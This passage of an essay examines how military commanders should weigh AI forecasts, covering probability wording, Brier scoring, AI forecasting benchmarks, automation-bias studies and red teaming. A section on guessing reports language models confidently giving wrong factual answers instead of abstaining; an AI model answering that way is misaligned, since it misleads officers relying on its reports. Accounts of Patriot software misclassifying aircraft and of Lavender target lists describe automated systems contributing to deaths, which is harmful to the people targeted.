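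The wording was probably not the only cause. The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the planners later moved it to the Bay of Pigs. Both sides also gave their accounts of the misunderstanding after the defeat, when each had a motive to blame the phrase. Still, "fair" could describe either a 30% or a 60% chance of success, which are very different prospects.

In 1951 an intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed attaching numbers to a few standard phrases. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. Many of his colleagues, whom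 he called the "poets", disliked the idea.

US intelligence agencies now use a scale of the same kind:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This scale would have prevented the use of "a fair chance", but it is too coarse for the general. The 60% threshold falls inside the range for "likely", so that word covers both a 57% chance, at which the general should stay put, and a 78% chance, at which he or she should attack. The software's 45% is on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", so the briefing's writer could defend either phrase.

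Critics usually object that numbers look more precise than the evidence behind them. The American rules address this by having analysts state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the evidence. The software's 45% might come from good data on roads, fuel and enemy guns, or mostly from a guess about whether the defenders will run. In the second case, a single prisoner's account could move the figure by 20 points, so the commander has good reason to seek one before deciding.

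### Scoring forecasters

A long record is the best guide to how much weight a forecaster deserves. It should show good calibration, but calibration isn't enough. If 60% of attacks succeed, a forecaster who gives every attack a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a commander choose between them. A useful forecaster also has good discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the attacks that succeed than to those that fail.

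The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

If the general attacks and fails, the staff scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the software scores 0.45² = 0.20. If the attack succeeds, the staff scores 0.09 and the software 0.30. Either way, one will look much better than the other, but a single battle is weak evidence of which was the better forecaster.

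Suppose the general starts out thinking that the true chance of victory is equally likely to be 70%, the general's own forecast, or 45%, the software's. A defeat is 1.8 times as likely if the software is right (55% against 30%), so one defeat should make the general about 65% sure that the software was right, which is far from proof. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the general would need, on average, more than 20 comparable battles in which the two gave the same conflicting forecasts.

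No general fights enough comparable battles to test a forecaster's probabilities, and if a warning stops an attack, nobody learns whether the attack would have failed. But a headquarters can score both the commander and the machine on smaller questions that come up every day, such as whether a convoy will arrive before dark or an enemy battalion will move by Thursday. Eisenhower did something similar when he asked for practice weather forecasts before D-Day. A good record on convoys is only indirect evidence about battles, but keeping score would quickly expose a badly overconfident forecaster.

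### How accurate are human analysts?

Intelligence agencies rarely keep such records, but one Canadian unit did. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability in the internal version of a report. Two outside experts checked what had happened.

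The analysts did well. In 94% of cases they were on the right side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The score breaks down as

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The analysts would have scored 0.240 by always stating the overall base rate. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improved that score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration worsened it by 0.016.

The analysts' forecasts were well calibrated, and the miscalibration that remained came mostly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the best correction changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 25% to 10%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. They may have been cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*,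 examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found good calibration and underconfidence. It did not find that easy topics alone explained the analysts' performance.

The main analysis left out forecasts too vague to score, which probably made accuracy look slightly better. Adding the forecasts with unclear outcomes would have raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating vague phrases such as "could" as 50% would have raised it to 0.097.

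There are two bigger obstacles to applying the result to the general's staff. The Canadian analysts were judging other people's actions, while the staff is judging a plan that it wrote and that the general likes. The study also excluded conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and the general is asking for one about what will happen if the force attacks.

### AI forecasters in 2026

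The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, are the usual human standard. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better) in an early comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In April 2026 superforecasters were still clearly ahead on questions drawn from prediction markets, by about 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

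By July the gap had closed on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasts about future events. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

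Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

Two live competitions avoid that problem, and their results agree with the institute's. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months.

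The forecasting platform Metaculus also matches ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. They had been ahead by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. A headquarters therefore needs to rely on the record of the system it is using, rather than on the reputation of AI forecasting in general.

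A military should check how a vendor produced its model's forecasting record. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters had tested it on questions whose answers were already known. A model asked to "predict" the result of a past battle may have read about the battle in training, so a vendor who tests a model on past campaigns has to rule this out.

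### Forecasting what happens if the general attacks

An AI can score well on ordinary forecasting questions and still answer conditional ones poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, reports that the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them. The staff thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters, and they expected better measurements within months.

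Even a good conditional forecast can mislead the general. Suppose commanders have mostly ordered attacks when they had good intelligence and plenty of fuel. Most attacks in the records will have succeeded, and a system that learned from those records might give any attack good odds simply because a commander had ordered it. The general needs a causal forecast, an estimate of how much the decision to attack would change the outcome, given the intelligence and fuel this force has.

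Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can fight the same battle twice. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. A headquarters could test its software this way in a military simulation, although this would show only that the software can forecast what happens in the simulation.

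AI models may also owe much of their forecasting skill to market prices. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost nothing to what a prediction market's public price already showed. Superforecasters added far more in the one round for which their forecasts were available. The group is little known, and its analysis came out in June, before the latest results. If it is right, though, AI could do much worse in a headquarters, where no market is pricing the attack.

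### Pfaff's objection to measuring reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is often the wrong standard for judging an AI system. He accepts it for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check the vehicle and retrain the software if it was wrong. He thinks it is a poor standard for plans, predictions and judgements of what the enemy intends. Nobody can verify these beforehand, and people may still dispute them afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a meaningless correlation.

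Pfaff would instead judge how well the whole combination of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings. Commanders would keep asking whether it presents the relevant information clearly, gives plausible and useful explanations, and revises them when events go differently. He also cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it.

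He is right that one result can't settle whether a plan was good, and the arithmetic of the Brier score supports this. But he goes too far if he means that forecasts about intentions can't have a track record. One of the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. That is a judgement about intentions, and it could be checked because the analysts named an event and a deadline.

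Pfaff's objection applies better to recommendations than to forecasts. Someone scoring the advice "wait for another brigade" would have to know how the attack would have gone without the extra brigade. But his alternative is harder to use than a score, since two officers could easily disagree about whether an explanation is plausible. A headquarters could sensibly score the forecasts that name an observable event and use Pfaff's questions for the rest.

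### Guessing when the model does not know

A forecast also depends on facts, such as how much weight a bridge can bear or how far a gun can fire. A language model that lacks one of these facts should leave the answer blank, but many guess.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor.

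These rates are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so they do not mean that half of GPT-6 Astra's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 50%, the first guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, so 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about 62 answers, and fewer than two are wrong. The two models know the same amount, but an officer can trust an answer from the second far more.

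The test covers factual recall, so a model that guesses a lot could still be a well-calibrated forecaster, especially if it can look facts up. A headquarters can reduce the danger by connecting the model to its own databases and having the staff check the few facts the forecast depends on most.

### Evidence on military questions

Some of the questions in these tests concern war. ForecastBench generates questions from several databases. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one of these is ACLED, which records political violence around the world. Other questions come from the forecasting programme at RAND, a research organisation that works closely with the US military. Companies already sell forecasts on related subjects. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* gives the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz as an example, and reports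 that the British company Mantic has worked for the British government.

This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't directly answer the general's question. Forecasting whether violence in a country will increase next month mostly means finding the recent trend. The attack on the town is a single event, in which the enemy is hiding its strength and will change its behaviour when the attack begins. The leading AI forecasters also get much of their information from published news, which probably contains little about the garrison. Software inside a headquarters could have better information, but its accuracy with secret and incomplete reports would need a separate test.

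Exercises offer one way to compare the staff's forecasts with the software's. In a large exercise, each could make hundreds of forecasts, including conditional ones such as whether a battalion will get across a river if it starts at dawn, and the umpires would know the outcomes. The results would show whether the software deserves more than 40% of the weight, the threshold for stopping the attack. They would somewhat overstate the accuracy of both staff and software if the soldiers playing the enemy fight in much the same way each time, because a real enemy has more freedom to do something unexpected.

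## Do officers change their minds when a machine disagrees?

A well-calibrated forecast of 45% doesn't help a general who ignores it. It can also do harm if it encourages the general to accept the software's figures out of habit and he then accepts a wrong one. Armed forces worry about both errors, which are known as algorithm aversion and automation bias. The evidence on them long came mainly from accidents and experiments on civilians, but researchers have now tested American cadets, senior American officers and Israeli military personnel.

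### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

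The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a less clear-cut account. Aegis recorded a plane that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but it did not label the plane an airliner, so the crew had to work that out. One operator reported a military code, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from an aircraft near the runway. Others told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. Somebody called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data.

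Rogers therefore believed subordinates who had misread a machine, rather than overruling the machine himself. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and tell him. The Vincennes incident is better evidence that a correct reading can fail to reach the commander than that commanders distrust machines.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 come closer to the opposite error. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to give it a wider picture. The Patriot crew's training had stressed fast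 reactions and trust in the system, and they had about a minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

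The Board also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas the Patriots defended. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification could produce as many false alarms as real ones. But the Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and crews who had stopped to question every alert might have let one through.

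Automation bias may not have caused the deaths of the Tornado's crew, because the term applies only when the person could have known the machine was wrong. The soldiers in the battery had a minute to decide, an incomplete picture and no signal from the jet. Much of the fault lay with those who had sent them to war without all their equipment and had taught them to trust the software.

### The aircraft test

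An experiment can separate these possibilities better than an accident can, because the researchers know what each person saw and control when the advice is wrong. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and were told after each whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds, they had ten or seven seconds, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer.

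The recommendation came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. One of the nine versions of a round had no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

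In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny bonus on their course mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves:

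| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

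Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. Across human and AI advisers, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them. Civilians reacted about equally to all four combinations of adviser type and testing.

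Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI than the civilians, and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

### Were the cadets better at judging AI, or at recognising aircraft?

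The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the civilians' 52% means that many had barely learned the task, and someone who is guessing has no reason to defend their first answer. The cadets mostly knew what they were looking at and could see when the adviser was wrong. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so differences in skill could still explain some of the gap.

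The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave many people their first experience of a chatbot that is fluent and sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from those three years. Civilians who took the test in 2025 might have been warier too.

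The two groups also differed in nationality and sex. The cadets were at an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The result is good evidence that these cadets were not especially gullible, but much weaker evidence that military training made them less gullible.

### Does keeping one's first answer show distrust?

Kahn and colleagues count every failure to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, which gives a rate of about 45% for both groups. The counts suggest that officers actually rejected correct advice less often than that.

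Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds. The advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258, and the cadets failed to switch in 229. If all 229 were cases of a cadet rejecting a correction, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly 90% of the rounds with correct advice, although cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

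If the cadets' first answers were wrong about as often as during practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds began with a mistake that the AI then correctly challenged. Cadets switched in 29 of these, or about half. On the same assumption, they gave in to wrong advice in only about one in ten of the rounds they had started with the right answer. These rough estimates depend on the practice scores being a fair guide, but they suggest that cadets could often tell good advice from bad.

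A cadet who sticks to a wrong answer doesn't necessarily distrust the machine. Suppose a cadet is 90% sure that an aircraft is hostile and believes that the AI is right three times out of four. If the AI says "friendly", the cadet's confidence that the aircraft is hostile should fall to 75%, which still favours answering "hostile". The cadet has taken the advice seriously, but a test that records only the final answer can't detect this. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

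A shift too small to reverse a yes-or-no answer in the aircraft test could matter a great deal to a general deciding whether to attack. A general whose estimate of the chance of success fell from 75% to 58% would still think the attack will probably succeed, but the estimate would now be below 60%, where attacking is a mistake.

Participants also had little to gain from following the adviser in this experiment, because it was right only half the time on a two-way question, no better than a coin toss. Anyone who ignored all of its advice would have lost nothing on average. Participants did not know this, though an attentive one might have suspected it by the fifth easy round. People would lose much more by ignoring a real system that was right 90% of the time, and they might come to follow it more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when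 a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiment did not cover the mistake of failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A headquarters could easily make this mistake if its software normally warns of fuel shortages and one day fails to do so.

An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions, for better or worse. The participants could look at the aircraft themselves and seemed confident enough in what they saw. A general can't see whether the enemy will hold a town, and so might rely on the software more than the participants did. Or the general might rely on experience instead, which is harder to check than a visible feature of an aircraft.

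### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports a larger study, closer to real military work. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants assessed intelligence about a possible target, from either the AI system or human analysts, and decided whether to approve a strike. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open which source people would trust more. They might defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or prefer humans because of the machine's limits and doubts about who would be accountable.

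In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of a study's three researchers says participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

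The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints in full, is slightly more cautious on the last point. It says that "explainable AI" features, which show people some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. It also says that trust varied with people's predispositions and what they thought was at stake.

Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is still the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer suggests, because it used a realistic system and a large military sample. But a preference for human sources does not show that people examined either source carefully. Officers could trust the AI less than human analysts and still trust both far too much. This would be the case if, for example, they approved 90% of the strikes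 analysts proposed and 80% of those the AI proposed, when only half of each deserved approval.

Because the system was proposing strikes, officers who doubted the machine and officers who were reluctant to kill civilians would both reject its advice, so the two motives are hard to tell apart when the expected harm is high. If a machine advised against an attack, distrust of the software would make an officer more inclined to go ahead, while concern about casualties would make the officer more inclined to wait. We therefore can't infer from the Israeli results whether a commander would resist a machine's advice to hold back.

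The finding about explanations is easier to apply. A bare "45%" gives the general nothing to examine. If the screen also shows that the estimate depends mainly on reinforcements arriving within a day, the general can ask the intelligence officer about the roads. The general might then find a mistake and reject the estimate for a good reason, or find none and take it more seriously.

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti, say that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best make people check the output for themselves. An explanation that makes officers approve more strikes has improved their judgement only if they still reject strikes based on poor intelligence.

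### The reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

Press reports from Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an investigation that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and called his own contribution a mere "stamp of approval". Sources also said that an internal check had found roughly one in ten identifications wrong.

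Israel's military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, in which an entry is not enough to make someone a lawful target. It has also said that analysts must independently investigate suggestions from a related system, Habsora, and get an officer's approval. When a recent film, *NAZA*, revived the subject, the military again said that people, not AI, make targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

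Other accounts support parts of the original report. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), American officials who had studied Israel's methods told Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of war but had moved much closer to autonomous processes than the United States ever had. Little information about these systems is public, but *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that there is still reason to be cautious about both their alleged capabilities and their role.

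Even if the 20-second checks happened as described, they don't necessarily show automation bias. A quick approval looks the same to an observer whether the officer wrongly trusts the machine to be nearly always right, or knows that it is wrong one time in ten and is following a policy set by superiors who accept that error rate.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony that former intelligence personnel gave to the newspaper *Haaretz*. They said that after October 2023 the military greatly loosened its rules on civilian deaths, pursued even very junior Hamas members and brought people without intelligence training into targeting work. An untrained reservist with permission to strike low-ranking suspects might approve names quickly no matter who or what had compiled the list.

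Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, the human check served to legitimise the bombardment, and training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

The number of targets also limits how carefully officers can check the software's advice. The former Israeli military chief Aviv Kochavi said that Habsora had produced 100 targets in a day in 2021, compared with 50 per year previously. Checking 100 targets takes 100 hours at an hour each, but about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. If a headquarters demands 100 strikes a day and has five analysts, they cannot check every target thoroughly, however little they trust the software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes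 a similar concern that critics raised about American targeting at a Washington hearing in September.

The experiment and the testimony can both be accurate. Israeli personnel were warier of the AI than of human analysts when they could judge for themselves. The officers who spoke to the press were working in a war, under rules and time pressure set by others. A commander who wants subordinates to challenge a machine has to give them time to do it and be willing to approve fewer strikes as a result.

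### What war-college officers say they trust

The participants closest in rank to the general were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whom Lushenko (2026) surveyed in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from such officers.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which shows people a series of imaginary cases whose features vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the technology from one to five. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each affected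 trust.

Officers' average trust, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when the technology had the highest level of precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest (about 3.8 and 3.4 on the original five-point scale). Trust was also relatively high for intelligence collection, at 0.68, and lower for strikes. Officers trusted AI more if humans kept some control over it and if it was subject to international regulation. When Lushenko showed them the same description at the start and at the end, their answers agreed 87% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

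These officers trusted AI, but with reservations. Their average trust stayed above the midpoint even at the lowest level of precision. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of what appears to be the same survey, reported that service members questioned the merits of working in teams with machines, which could also be consistent with an average of 3.4 out of 5.

The survey is less informative about advice. Lushenko presents it as a study of AI in strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology based on the ground, in the air or in space, which sounds more like a drone than a planning tool. The descriptions also told them how precise the technology was and how the operation had turned out, neither of which a general would know when looking at a 45% forecast. Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do when they disagree with a machine. An officer could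 rate their trust in the headquarters' software at four out of five and still decide that a particular forecast had left something out.

Intelligence gathering was among the uses that officers trusted most. This is encouraging for decision-support systems, because gathering intelligence resembles advising a commander more than carrying out a strike does. Officers' preference for human control also suggests that they will listen to a system more readily if they know they can overrule it.

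### A machine that says the favoured plan will fail

None of these studies tested a senior commander who hears from a machine that a favoured plan will probably fail. The cadets had formed their opinions of each aircraft a few seconds earlier and had no reason to want it to be hostile. The Israeli participants judged targets that somebody else had proposed. The war-college officers did not have to decide anything.

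The general has spent a week on the plan, has praised it in front of the staff and may have promised a superior that the town will fall. This could make the software's 45% forecast harder to accept than a correction about a wing tip, particularly if power makes people take less advice, as See and colleagues' experiments suggest. But a general has days to examine a forecast, can order the staff to check its assumptions and knows that a mistake will get people killed. Experiments with seven-second decisions may therefore understate how carefully commanders would treat a warning.

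A war college could test this in a planning exercise where each officer chooses a course of action and estimates its chance of success. Each officer would then receive a second estimate, 15 percentage points higher or lower than their own, with a short explanation. Some would be told that it came from software, and others that it came from an experienced staff officer. The researchers would record how much each officer revised their estimate and whether they changed the plan.

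Including higher estimates would help distinguish distrust of machines from dislike of bad news. If officers moved their own estimates eight points towards the staff officer's but only two towards the software's, whether it was higher or lower, they would be discounting the machine. If they moved eight points towards any higher estimate and two towards any lower one, they would be discounting bad news, and better software would not solve the problem. The exercise could also give the estimate to some officers before they briefed the plan to their colleagues and to others afterwards, to show whether commanders listen less once they have defended a plan in front of colleagues.

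## Does a dissenting machine help or silence the people around the commander?

The general sees the software's 45% estimate in the briefing, and so do the intelligence officer who privately thought the odds were even and the supply officer who called the fuel shortage "manageable". Their reaction matters because they may know things about the attack that the software's estimate does not reflect.

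Software that contradicts the commander might make it easier for staff to speak. Once a low figure is on the screen, the supply officer can say that the software may be right about fuel, without being the first to criticise the plan. But staff might also say less. If the software has already flagged a problem, they may see no need to annoy the general by repeating it. If it hasn't, they may assume there is no problem.

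Suppose a supply officer reports half of the serious flaws in a commander's plans, and the software independently detects and reports 30% of them. If the officer behaves as before, the share of flaws that nobody reports falls from 50% to 35%. If the software's objections encourage the officer to report 70% of flaws, that share falls to 21%. But if the officer relies on the software to object and reports only 20%, it rises to 56%, which is worse than having no software.

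Better software reduces this danger. If it detected 60% of flaws, fewer would go unreported than before, even if the officer stopped reporting them altogether. But no software will detect every flaw. It may have no data, for example, on whether a battalion's soldiers have lost faith in their commander, and it can't make up for officers becoming less candid about a flaw like that.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

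Organisations have long tried to make objecting safer by making it somebody's job. A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured view, whether or not the objection is sincere. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared problem-solving groups that included a member who sincerely held a minority view with groups that had one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

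One likely reason is that a sincere dissenter risks disapproval, which suggests they have a serious reason to object, whereas a devil's advocate would have objected to any plan. Having software play the devil's advocate removes the personal risk but doesn't make the objection sincere.

The general's software is not necessarily a devil's advocate, however. A simulation that gives this attack a 45% chance of success might have given a better plan 80%. A language model told to argue against whatever plan the staff has written is much closer to the role Nemeth and colleagues tested. Their experiments measured ideas and solutions, so they don't show whether a devil's advocate encourages quiet people to voice doubts they already had.

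### Red teams in the United States and Israel

A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan and its assumptions. Armed forces also use the term for people who play the enemy in an exercise, as Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, did in Millennium Challenge 2002. This American exercise cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them. He then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

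The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They also restricted what Van Riper's side could do, for example by ordering it to expose some of its air defences. Van Riper gave up command of the enemy force partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the result. As with the Midway war game, the organisers had a good reason to restart, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise the later phases. The restrictions are harder to defend, because they stopped the exercise from testing whether the plan would work against an enemy free to resist it.

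Red teams that question a plan's assumptions became a formal part of American planning after the invasion of Iraq. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that the Army founded a school for them in 2004 and that many major commands had adopted similar methods within a decade. In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The team challenged the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

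According to Gerber, the planners accepted that the red team might be right but had no clear way to act on it. They could not write a formal contingency plan without an order, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The red team had made it safe to object, but that was not enough for the objection to reach the commander.

The Army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and spent its $2.5 million on other priorities, according to *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026). In September 2024 Oren found only 235 red-team positions in the whole Army, including the reserves. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages. Gerber blames the decline on lack of time and money and on resistance to being challenged. Both writers want more red teaming, but they rely on experience, interviews and historical examples. Neither compares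 similar plans made with and without a red team, so it is hard to say how much the Army lost by cutting back.

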